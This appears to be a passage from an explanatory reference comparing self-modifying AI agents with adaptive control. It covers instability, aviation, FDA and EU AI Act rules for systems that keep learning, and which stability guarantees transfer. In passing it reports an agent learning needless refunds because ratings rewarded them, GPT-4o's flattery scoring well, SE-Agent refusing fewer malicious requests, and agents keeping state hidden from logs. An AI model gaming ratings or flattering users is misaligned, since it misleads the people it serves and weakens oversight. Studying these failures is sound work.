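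The collapse at round 60 was sudden, like a burst, but Shao and colleagues report no recovery. In a burst, large errors correct the parameters, but here the wrong rule earned high ratings, so the feedback confirmed it. The rise and fall in clarifying questions is not a burst either, because the agent was responding to a real change in its tasks.

None of the three studies shows bursting, but they may have been too short to reveal it. The longest stream had 200 tasks, whereas the controllers Anderson described worked well for about a week before they failed. An agent could burst if its mistakes eventually brought bad feedback. For example, if the company's accountants also rated the service agent, a run of needless refunds would earn poor ratings and the agent would drop the habit. Once those ratings were gone from its memory, another lucky refund could start the cycle again.

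## Rules for aircraft, medical devices and high-risk AI that learn in service

An agent that rewrites its own instructions may soon differ from the version its maker tested. Regulators who approve safety-critical products face the same problem, because they base each approval on evidence about a particular system. The planned aviation standard for machine learning covers only models that have stopped learning. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan for future changes to it. The European Union's AI Act lets some systems keep learning without a new assessment if their makers specified the changes in advance.

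### Aviation: approving one trained model

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared range of conditions, and strict control over which version is installed. It also says that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". If a model kept learning in flight, its learning process would include data nobody had checked, and the safety evidence would describe an earlier version of the model.

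SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a joint standard for machine learning since 2019. EUROCAE (2021) limited it to "offline" learning, in which developers train a model on historical data in a separate environment, so it excluded learning in operation. The standard was still unpublished in August 2025, when the committee presented *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) to US officials, so its scope could have changed since 2021.

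In its March 2024 guidance, EASA says it expects to draw on this standard for ways to show compliance. The guidance also restricts where machine learning may be used. Aviation engineers grade software from level A, where a fault could destroy the aircraft, to level E, where a fault has no effect on safety. At first, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only below level B, and models trained on unlabelled data only at level D. A neural network that steered an airliner would normally be at level A, so this guidance would exclude it even if its weights never changed.

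Newer documents go further, but in September 2026 they were still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, these leave reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026). However, reinforcement learning doesn't have to happen in flight, because a model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and engineers can freeze its weights before installing it.

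### Medical devices: approving a plan for changes

The maker of a medical device in the United States normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change. A *predetermined change control plan* removes this requirement for changes that FDA has authorised along with the device. FDA first finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance broadened the draft's scope from machine learning alone to AI in device software generally.

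Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that such a plan describes the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact.

Suppose a program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its maker plans to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The method would state where the new images come from, how the maker keeps them separate from the test images, and what score a retrained version must reach. The impact assessment would consider, for example, whether retraining could make the program worse on older scanners, and how the tests would detect this.

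The maker can release the retrained version under the plan, without a new application, only if it passes the plan's tests. Teaching the program to find tumours would need a new submission, because that is a different medical use and the plan doesn't mention it. The maker would generally have to go back to FDA to loosen the tests, too.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, is an early example of software whose maker used a change control plan for later modifications. It shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart.

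The process suits updates released in steps, because the maker has to validate each version before installing it. FDA's guidance allows a plan to include automatic updates, so it doesn't rule out frequent learning in principle. But a program that changed after every patient would have to be tested after every patient, and hospitals often learn the correct diagnosis only days or weeks later.

The protection also depends on how the maker uses the test. Suppose a version must find at least 180 of 200 strokes, or 90%. A version that really finds only 88% will pass about 23% of the time by luck. If the maker tries five such versions, each on fresh cases, the chance that at least one passes is

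$$1 - 0.77^5 \approx 0.73.$$

A plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test after each failure. Reusing the same 200 cases would be worse still, because the maker could gradually tune the program to them.

A fixed pass mark limits the slow decline that can occur when a company compares each version only with the previous one. But a program that starts at 96% accuracy could fall to 90% and still pass, so the plan needs a second rule to preserve the original accuracy.

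### The AI Act: changes fixed at the first assessment

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring and credit scoring, and AI safety components in certain regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the text as amended in July 2026.

Article 15(4) requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will shape the system's later inputs. They must also address any such feedback loops that remain. For example, a hiring program that learns from the performance of people the company hired gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done. If it wrongly gives one group low scores and the company rejects those applicants, the program loses the data that could have corrected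 the scores.

This wording fits performative prediction well, but it covers only some of the failures seen in adaptive control. Parameter drift can start with an outside disturbance, and the MIT rule can become unstable even with an exact model and unbiased data. Article 15(1) is broader because it requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Neither provision sets a numerical limit or prescribes a method such as leakage or a dead zone.

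Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, a change does not count as substantial if the maker specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The maker must also tell customers about such changes in the instructions for use.

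The exemption applies to changes in "the high-risk AI system and its performance", so a maker probably has to document how performance may change, not only that the weights will change. For the hiring program, the maker might specify monthly retraining on the condition that accuracy stays above a given level for every group of applicants.

For most of the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, the maker carries out the assessment without an outside body. A maker could therefore describe the permitted changes very broadly, and no outsider would have to agree before release. Authorities can still demand the documentation later and act against a system that breaks the rules.

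Monitoring after release is needed to catch problems that the first assessment missed. According to a recital reproduced by the AI Act Explorer, such monitoring is key to handling the risks of systems that continue to learn. Makers must keep automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. A maker who kept only six months of logs could lose early evidence of drift that develops over a longer period.

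None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It gave delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the main reasons, and left Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged. It also added a provision relevant to learning systems, which allows makers and users of AI, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. For systems outside the high-risk category, the provision mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

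High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. This may be a problem for makers of systems that keep learning, because these systems never had a first assessment under the Act, where the maker could have specified the changes in advance. The exemption therefore gives the maker a reason to freeze the system, or at least to keep its updates small.

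The Act applies to medical devices alongside the existing device rules, but it affects aircraft only indirectly. When the European Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the part of the Act that contains Article 15(4), the duty on feedback loops. The exemption for changes fixed in advance is in Article 43(4), which is in a different part, so it doesn't automatically apply to aviation.

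### What each approach holds fixed

The table compares the approaches. The last column gives the closest equivalent in control engineering.

| Approach | What is fixed in advance | Who checks it first | Closest control method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned aviation standard | The trained model, including its parameters | The aviation authority | A controller with fixed gains |
| FDA change control plan | The range of changes and the test each must pass | FDA | Testing a new controller before switching to it |
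| AI Act, Article 43(4) | The range of changes to the system and its performance | Often the maker alone; an outside body for some products | Projection, with limits the designer chooses |

The comparison with projection is loose, because projection enforces its limits on every update, while under Article 43(4) the limits are in a document and the maker has to build the mechanism that enforces them. In both cases, the protection depends on how well someone chooses the limits.

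The FDA's approach and the AI Act both describe permitted changes mainly by what the system does. This makes sense for neural networks, since how far the weights move is a poor guide to how much a network forgets. Direct limits on parameters suit simpler systems, such as the adaptive component on the Space Launch System, because engineers can analyse the whole permitted range before launch.

FDA's approach gives the strongest protection of those that allow change, because someone other than the maker reviews both the limits and the test. But a test detects only changes in what it measures. After saving its strategies, SE-Agent solved more software problems but refused far fewer malicious requests, so it would have passed any test that checked only whether its code worked.

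### The argument over freezing

The case for freezing a model is that evidence about it stays valid. If a frozen model fails, investigators can run the same version on the same inputs to look for the cause. Every customer has that version, so when one finds a fault, the others can be warned. The system also cannot drift or burst, because both require parameters that change.

The reply is that a frozen system can fail without changing at all. Suppose a program detects 90% of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who don't. If one patient in ten has the disease, half of its alarms are correct. If the hospital starts screening healthier people and only one in fifty has it, the share of correct alarms is

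$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%.$$

Nothing in the program has changed, but a doctor who trusts it as before will now usually be wrong.

Fixed controllers can also become unstable when flight conditions change, because a gain that is safe in thin air can make an aircraft oscillate in dense air. EASA accepts that AI systems can be sensitive to changes in their operating context, and suggests that authorities ask how an operator will detect falling performance and shifts in the data.

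Both arguments are right about a real cost, and a simple calculation shows how to balance them. Suppose changing surroundings raise a frozen system's error rate by $a$ percentage points a month, and an update removes this increase. Let $b$ be the expected harm from a faulty update, measured as extra error multiplied by the months it lasts. With an update every $T$ months, the average extra error is

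$$\frac{aT}{2} + \frac{b}{T},$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2b/a}$.

If the error rises by 0.1 points a month, and each update has a 5% chance of adding 4 points for one month, then $b$ is 0.2 and the best interval between updates is two months. The average extra error is then 0.2 points, compared with about 0.6 for yearly updates and 6 for daily updates that each carry the same risk. Small daily updates might each be less risky, but their faults could also add up.

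By this calculation, permanent freezing is best only if the surroundings never change or updates are extremely risky. Better tests lower $b$, which makes more frequent updates worthwhile and is a good argument for FDA's approach. For most medical and office software, a model that stays frozen between tested releases seems best, provided someone monitors it.

This doesn't work when conditions change faster than anyone can test a new version. The X-15 went from near-vacuum to dense air within about a minute. Engineers can handle some of these changes with a fixed rule that sets the gain from measured speed and air pressure, because they can test the whole rule beforehand. They cannot write such a rule for unforeseen damage, so an aircraft would need some ability to adapt in flight to handle it.

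## Which guarantees carry over to AI agents

Nobody can retest an aircraft after every change it makes to itself in flight. Tests alone would also take too long, since showing that 100 aircraft can each fly safely for 10,000 hours would require a million hours of flight tests (Kim and Ng, 2004, *Stable adaptive control with online learning*). A theorem can cover every change in advance, but only if its premises hold, as the Rohrs experiments showed. The table lists six guarantees from control and online learning, along with the premises an AI agent usually fails to meet.

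| Guarantee | Main premises | Nearest AI equivalent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded parameters | A fixed set of allowed values, or leakage | Weights kept near their starting values; a size limit on memory | A link between size and behaviour |
| Vanishing error | The right form of model, no lasting disturbance, an accurate error signal | Falling loss or rising ratings | A measurement of the real error |
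| Correct parameters | Persistent excitation, and parameters that data can tell apart | Training on varied tasks | A unique right answer |
| Stability under slow adaptation | A loop that is stable with frozen parameters; small steps in the right average direction | Small training steps, infrequent edits | A measure of how far an edit moves behaviour |
| Safe switching | A model of the plant, or a limit on its response | Tests before a new version takes over | A prediction of what follows the switch |
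| Low regret | A known loss at every step, usually convex (bowl-shaped) | Learning from scored tasks | The effect of actions on later tasks |

### Bounded parameters, unbounded behaviour

A plant can run away while its controller's parameters stay within limits. In an example from Kim and Ng, the controller alternates between two settings. These matrices turn the plant's state at one step into its state at the next:

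$$D_{\text{odd}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad D_{\text{even}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each setting is stable alone, as in the earlier example of alternating controllers. But a deviation of 1 can first grow to almost 39, and it takes about 60 steps to fall below 1 again. If the controller switches before then, the other setting amplifies the remaining deviation. Switching at every step makes the deviation grow about a hundredfold every two steps.

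Boundedness is an even weaker guarantee for a language model. The model's output is always formally bounded because it consists of tokens from a finite list, but this doesn't limit the harm it can do, since a command that deletes a company's records can be as short as one that deletes an empty folder.

A limit on parameters is useful when someone can work out which behaviours it allows. Engineers can do this for the single gain factor on the Space Launch System, but nobody can do it for every set of weights within some distance of a language model's current ones, or for every memory file under 200 lines. The saved rule that put membership numbers into a dinner message would have fitted on one line, so a 200-line limit would not have excluded it.

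### Zero error, and the many weights that produce it

The proof that a controller's error goes to zero assumes that the controller can measure the error. An agent can usually measure only a substitute, such as a rating or a test score, and optimizing that substitute doesn't guarantee good work. For example, GPT-4o's flattery scored well with users without making its answers better.

In the standard linear problem, a controller needs persistent excitation to reach the right parameters, even when its error signal is accurate. Gaudio and colleagues note that once it reaches them, it also produces the correct output for inputs that did not occur during learning.

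No amount of data can single out the weights of a neural network in this way, because many sets of weights give identical outputs for every input. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, and a layer of 512 units can be reordered in more than $10^{1166}$ ways.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Stability of Online Active Learning in Large-Scale Neural Systems*, analyse networks that keep learning from their prediction errors. They show that the output error can vanish while the weights drift among equivalent solutions. Their proof that the weights settle requires persistent excitation, damping, reversible layers, and activation functions that never switch between rising and falling. These conditions are strong, because the activation functions common in language models dip before they rise, and a layer that compresses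 a camera image into a few numbers permanently loses information, so it is not reversible. The damping in their learning law is also a form of leakage, which normally shifts parameters away from their true values.

Drifting between weights that always give the same answers is harmless. Drift is dangerous when the weights, or written rules, agree on the data so far but differ elsewhere, as with the rule about membership numbers. An agent therefore needs data that separate rules that would behave differently later, but it doesn't need to find the one true set of parameters. Engineers can calculate how many frequencies are enough for a linear plant, but there is no such calculation for the tasks an office assistant might get next year.

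### How often an adapting agent may switch

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) studies agents that adjust a controller while switching between controllers. Slow adaptation and infrequent switching can each be safe alone, and the paper's theorem shows how they interact.

Let $V$ be a Lyapunov function that measures the plant's deviation. The theorem assumes that the parameters stay in a bounded set, and that three constants are known:

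- With frozen parameters, $V$ falls at a relative rate of at least $\gamma$ under every controller.
- If the parameters change no faster than $\rho$, their movement raises $V$ at a relative rate of at most $L\rho$.
- A switch multiplies $V$ by at most $\nu$.

If the average time between switches is $T$, then $V$ changes from one switch to the next by a factor of at most

$$\nu\, e^{-(\gamma - L\rho)T}.$$

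This is below one, and the deviation dies out, when

$$T > \frac{\ln \nu}{\gamma - L\rho}.$$

If $\gamma = 1$, $L = 2$ and $\nu = 2$, with time in seconds, the minimum interval between switches is about 1.2 seconds at an adaptation rate of $\rho = 0.2$ and about 3.5 seconds at $\rho = 0.4$. An agent that switches every three seconds is safe at the lower rate, where the bound on $V$ falls by two thirds per switch. At the higher rate the bound grows by 10% per switch, so the theorem's guarantee no longer applies. At $\rho = 0.5$, no interval is long enough for the guarantee to apply.

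An agent that always picks the controller that currently looks best may switch too often. Eslami and Yu prevent this with hysteresis, which also keeps a thermostat from rapidly turning on and off. The agent computes a score and changes controllers only when the score rises above $h$ or falls below $-h$. If the score can move by at most $M$ per second, switches are at least $2h/M$ seconds apart. With $h = 0.5$ and $M = 0.25$, that is four seconds, which is long enough for the faster adaptation in the example.

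Delay reduces the same margin. In a companion result without adaptation, $\beta\tau$ replaces $L\rho$, where $\tau$ is the total delay from reasoning, looking things up and calling tools, and $\beta$ is the plant's sensitivity to that delay. With the constants from Eslami and Yu's simulations, $\gamma = 0.609$ and $\beta = 2.5$, a delay of 0.24 seconds reduces the margin to zero. Language models in control loops typically work on a scale of seconds to minutes, so this plant would be too fast for them.

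### What the simulations support

The simulated plant is a linear system with two state variables, and the simulation includes no language model. For switching alone, the theorem gives a minimum of 1.30 seconds. Eslami and Yu report the observed boundary as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the true boundary should not be above 1.30 seconds. If 1.35 is right, the estimated constants are slightly off.

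They also tested adaptation, switching and delay together, using a "stability budget" that subtracts a penalty for each from $\gamma$. With slow adaptation, a switch every four seconds and a short delay, the remaining margin was $+0.217$ and the plant settled. With fast adaptation, a switch every 0.4 seconds and a longer delay, the margin was $-4.66$ and the plant diverged.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. The adapted parameter does not appear in the published equation for the plant, so the adaptation rate could not have affected the outcome. The margin in the second case is still $-1.86$ when adaptation is left out of the calculation, so switching and delay are enough to explain the divergence.

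The general theorem behind this budget also has a problem, because two of its conditions can both hold only if the parameters are zero. It requires $V$ to stay above a positive multiple of the squared size of the parameters, and to shrink towards zero when the parameters are frozen. The narrower theorem about adaptation and switching avoids the contradiction because its $V$ has to vanish only with the plant's deviation.

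Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants may be hard to bound when a language model makes the decisions, and they leave methods for estimating them to future work. An engineer can calculate $L$ for a numerical gain from the plant's equations, but nobody knows how to calculate it for an instruction like "be more careful with refunds".

A text edit also isn't slow adaptation in the control-theory sense, which means that parameters move only a little in a given time. An agent that edits its instructions once a month adapts rarely, but a single edit can reverse the agent's behavior. In the theorem, such an edit counts as a switch, and $\nu$ is the most that one edit can worsen the situation. Without a bound on $\nu$, no waiting time is long enough to be provably safe.

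### Checking a controller before it takes over

Kim and Ng's monitor checks each setting that the learning algorithm proposes and rejects those that could make the loop unstable, so the algorithm itself does not need to be analysed. The plant must be linear and known, the first controller must be stable, and the proposed gains must have some limit.

Let $D_{t-1}, D_{t-2}, \ldots$ be the matrices for the settings in recent use, and $\hat D$ the matrix for the proposed one. The monitor looks at windows of $N$ steps that begin under the old settings and end with $j$ steps under the new one. It accepts the proposal only if

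$$\left\lVert \hat D^{\,j} D_{t-1} D_{t-2} \cdots D_{t-N+j} \right\rVert \le 1 - \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } j = 1, \ldots, N,$$

where the double bars mean the largest factor by which the product can amplify a state, and $\varepsilon$ is a small safety margin. If any of these checks fails, the old setting stays. The deviation therefore shrinks over every window, and Kim and Ng prove that the state stays bounded for any bounded disturbance and any learning algorithm.

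With windows of 150 steps, the monitor limited switches between the two alternating settings to about one every 140 steps, and the state stayed small.

Their second test was a simulated Boeing 747 with two sensors that alternated as the less reliable one. A learning algorithm estimated how noisy each sensor was, and standard software then computed the controller. In rare cases, an update overshot and made the estimated variance negative, even though a variance cannot be negative. The software then set the sensor gains to zero, so the autopilot stopped using its sensor readings and the aircraft oscillated more and more. With the monitor running, it rejected the faulty gains and the aircraft remained stable. Kim and Ng had not designed the monitor for this bug, and simply forbidding negative values would not have fixed it.

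The check can reject controllers that would have been safe. Some caution is unavoidable, because no general procedure can always decide whether the state will stay bounded, even with only two settings. Uncertainty about the plant adds to the computation. If the plant might follow either of two models at each step, a window of 150 steps has $2^{150}$ combinations to check, although Kim and Ng say much shorter windows are often enough.

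The switching rule of Saccani and colleagues allows a switch whenever the plant is close enough to rest, with no minimum time between switches. In simulations of two robots passing through a narrow valley, the controller tried to update every tenth of a second. Over 50 runs, its average loss was 35.1% lower than that of a controller trained beforehand, and 40.3% lower when the robots were subjected to sudden pushes.

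Software teams do something similar when they test a new version of an agent before release. But a test suite only samples the agent's behaviour, while the monitor's inequality covers every bounded disturbance. If an agent passes 1,000 independent test tasks, its failure rate on similar tasks is probably below 0.3%. That result is little evidence of how the agent will handle a new kind of task, or how it will behave after 200 more edits to its memory.

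### Low regret is weaker than stability

Low regret against the best fixed choice in hindsight seems the easiest guarantee to carry over to AI agents, because many regret bounds hold for any sequence of data and require no model of the world.

Gaudio and colleagues compare the two kinds of analysis on the problem of fitting a known formula to incoming data. The usual regret analysis lets the total grow like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. A Lyapunov argument keeps it below a constant for ever. Take the rule from the start of this reference, which divides each correction by $m + x^2$, with $m = 1$, inputs no larger than 10 and an estimate that starts off by 2. Its squared errors can never add up to more than

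$$(1 + 10^2)\times 2^2 = 404.$$

If the first input is 10, the first error is 20, which accounts for 400 of the limit on total squared error. After that, at most four errors can be as large as 1.

A regret of $\sqrt{T}$ allows much worse behaviour. Suppose an autopilot flies perfectly except at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, when it briefly loses control and incurs a loss of 1. After a million steps it has lost control 1,000 times. Its average regret is 0.001 and still falling, so it is doing well by the usual standard of online learning.

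Regret can also stay at zero during a runaway. Suppose the loss at each moment is the squared error in a car's speed, and the throttle affects the speed only from the next moment on. For the speeds that actually occurred, every throttle setting has the same loss, so the regret is zero even if the car accelerates without limit. A stricter definition compares the actual loss with the loss that would have resulted from using a fixed setting from the beginning. That comparison reveals the runaway, but it requires a model of the car or a separate trial.

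An agent that learns from customers' ratings is in the same position. If its refunds attract people who want more refunds, ordinary regret compares its choices with alternatives for the customers who came, but doesn't measure how those choices affected who came. The school example in performative prediction had this flaw, where a mixture of models had low regret but was wrong about every student. Standard regret theorems also assume convex losses, which neural networks generally don't have.

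### The dispute over transfer

Annaswamy, a co-author of the comparison by Gaudio and colleagues, thinks adaptive control and machine learning share enough mathematics for each to improve the other. For example, many machine learning methods that speed up gradient descent by reusing earlier steps are unsuited to inputs that change over time. The comparison describes how researchers used techniques from adaptive control to build a fast version that stays stable with such inputs.

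*Online Algorithms and Policies Using Adaptive and Machine Learning Approaches* (Annaswamy, Guha and colleagues, 2021) combines reinforcement learning and adaptive control in one controller. Reinforcement learning sets the overall strategy for an idealised plant, and an adaptive inner loop makes the real plant behave like the ideal one. The controller is guaranteed to be stable when the uncertainty is in the plant's parameters. This guarantee comes from the inner loop, whose learning rule is simple enough to analyse.

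*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, extends this division of labour. The model acts as a slow supervisor that sets targets, limits or gains, and a conventional controller keeps the plant stable. The survey treats the model's weaknesses as familiar problems, with slow answers as delays, failed calls as lost messages, and false answers as a disturbance. If the model's setting is wrong by at most $\delta$, and the controller's command changes by at most $\kappa$ for each unit of change in that setting, the command is wrong by at most $\kappa\delta$. A loop that tolerates bounded disturbances will then stay near its intended behaviour.

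Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem". They also concede that the error is "not yet a bounded disturbance", because language models can be confidently wrong and their stated probabilities are not a reliable guide to the true error rate. Even a bound that holds with high probability can still fail often. If a supervisor answers once a minute and the error exceeds the bound in one answer in 1,000, the bound fails about ten times a week.

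A sceptic can use these admissions to make most of the case that the guarantees do not carry over to AI agents. Defining a Lyapunov function requires a complete list of the system's state, and Wang found that agents can retain state that ordinary logs do not record. It also requires a target, and "be a good assistant" defines neither a point from which to measure distance nor an error.

Another objection to treating the error as a disturbance is that an agent's mistakes depend on its past actions, which shape the situations it meets and the notes it learns from. Control engineers faced the same problem with unmodelled dynamics, which proofs for bounded disturbances did not cover.

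Lessons from adaptive control can be useful without a theorem. Comparing each version of an agent with a fixed older one is sensible whether or not anyone can write down a Lyapunov function. But intuition about feedback is unreliable. Averaging the MIT rule's corrections looked like a precaution, and it made the loop less stable. Mareels could calculate this in advance for the controller, but a developer has to find out by experiment whether a borrowed remedy helps an agent, so it is better to treat the remedy as a hypothesis.

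### Physical plants and open-ended work

The theorems are most likely to carry over when an agent supervises a machine that engineers already understand. Suppose an agent chooses the target temperature for a building, and software restricts the target to between 18 and 23 °C. The agent's choice is then at most 5 degrees from the best target in that range, however badly it reasons. If the heating loop is stable and roughly linear, the building's temperature also stays bounded, however often the agent changes the target. Engineers don't need to know how often the language model is wrong, because the bound comes from the restriction. The agent may still choose a target that leaves people cold, since stability doesn't guarantee a good target.

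If the agent may also change the heating controller's gains, limits on each gain are no longer enough, as the two alternating settings showed. The designer then needs a minimum time between switches or a monitor like Kim and Ng's. Both are realistic for a building, where a ten-second delay hardly matters, but much less so for a language model that steers a fast aircraft directly.

Du and Chan find that guarantees get weaker as the model moves closer to the fast loop. At one end, LLM4PLC has a language model write code for industrial controllers, and conventional tools verify the code before anyone runs it. In SayCan, a language model proposes a robot's next steps and a second program filters out those the robot cannot carry out. At the other end, RT-2 turns images and instructions directly into robot movements and has essentially no formal guarantee. Even for supervisors, they found almost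 no stability proofs that include the language model. Most of these systems therefore have a design that would allow a guarantee, but no one has yet proved one.

None of the six guarantees transfers in a useful form to open-ended work such as programming, research or customer service. A regret bound may still hold for a simple part of the system, such as a rule that chooses between two prompts, but it guarantees only a low average loss by whatever score the developer chose. Conformal prediction, a technique from Du and Chan's survey, lets a planner ask for help when several answers remain plausible and limits how often the planner is wrong. Its usual guarantee depends on new tasks resembling the ones used for calibration, and they can stop doing so when an agent changes its own tasks or instructions.

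Developers can still copy one feature of Kim and Ng's monitor, protection that does not depend on how the learner works. An agent whose only way to pay is a prepaid card holding $100 cannot spend more than that, whatever it has written in its memory. A program that runs on a copy of a database cannot damage the original. These limits are as dependable as the software that enforces them, but each covers only one kind of harm. The card does not stop the agent from emailing a customer's medical records to the wrong person.
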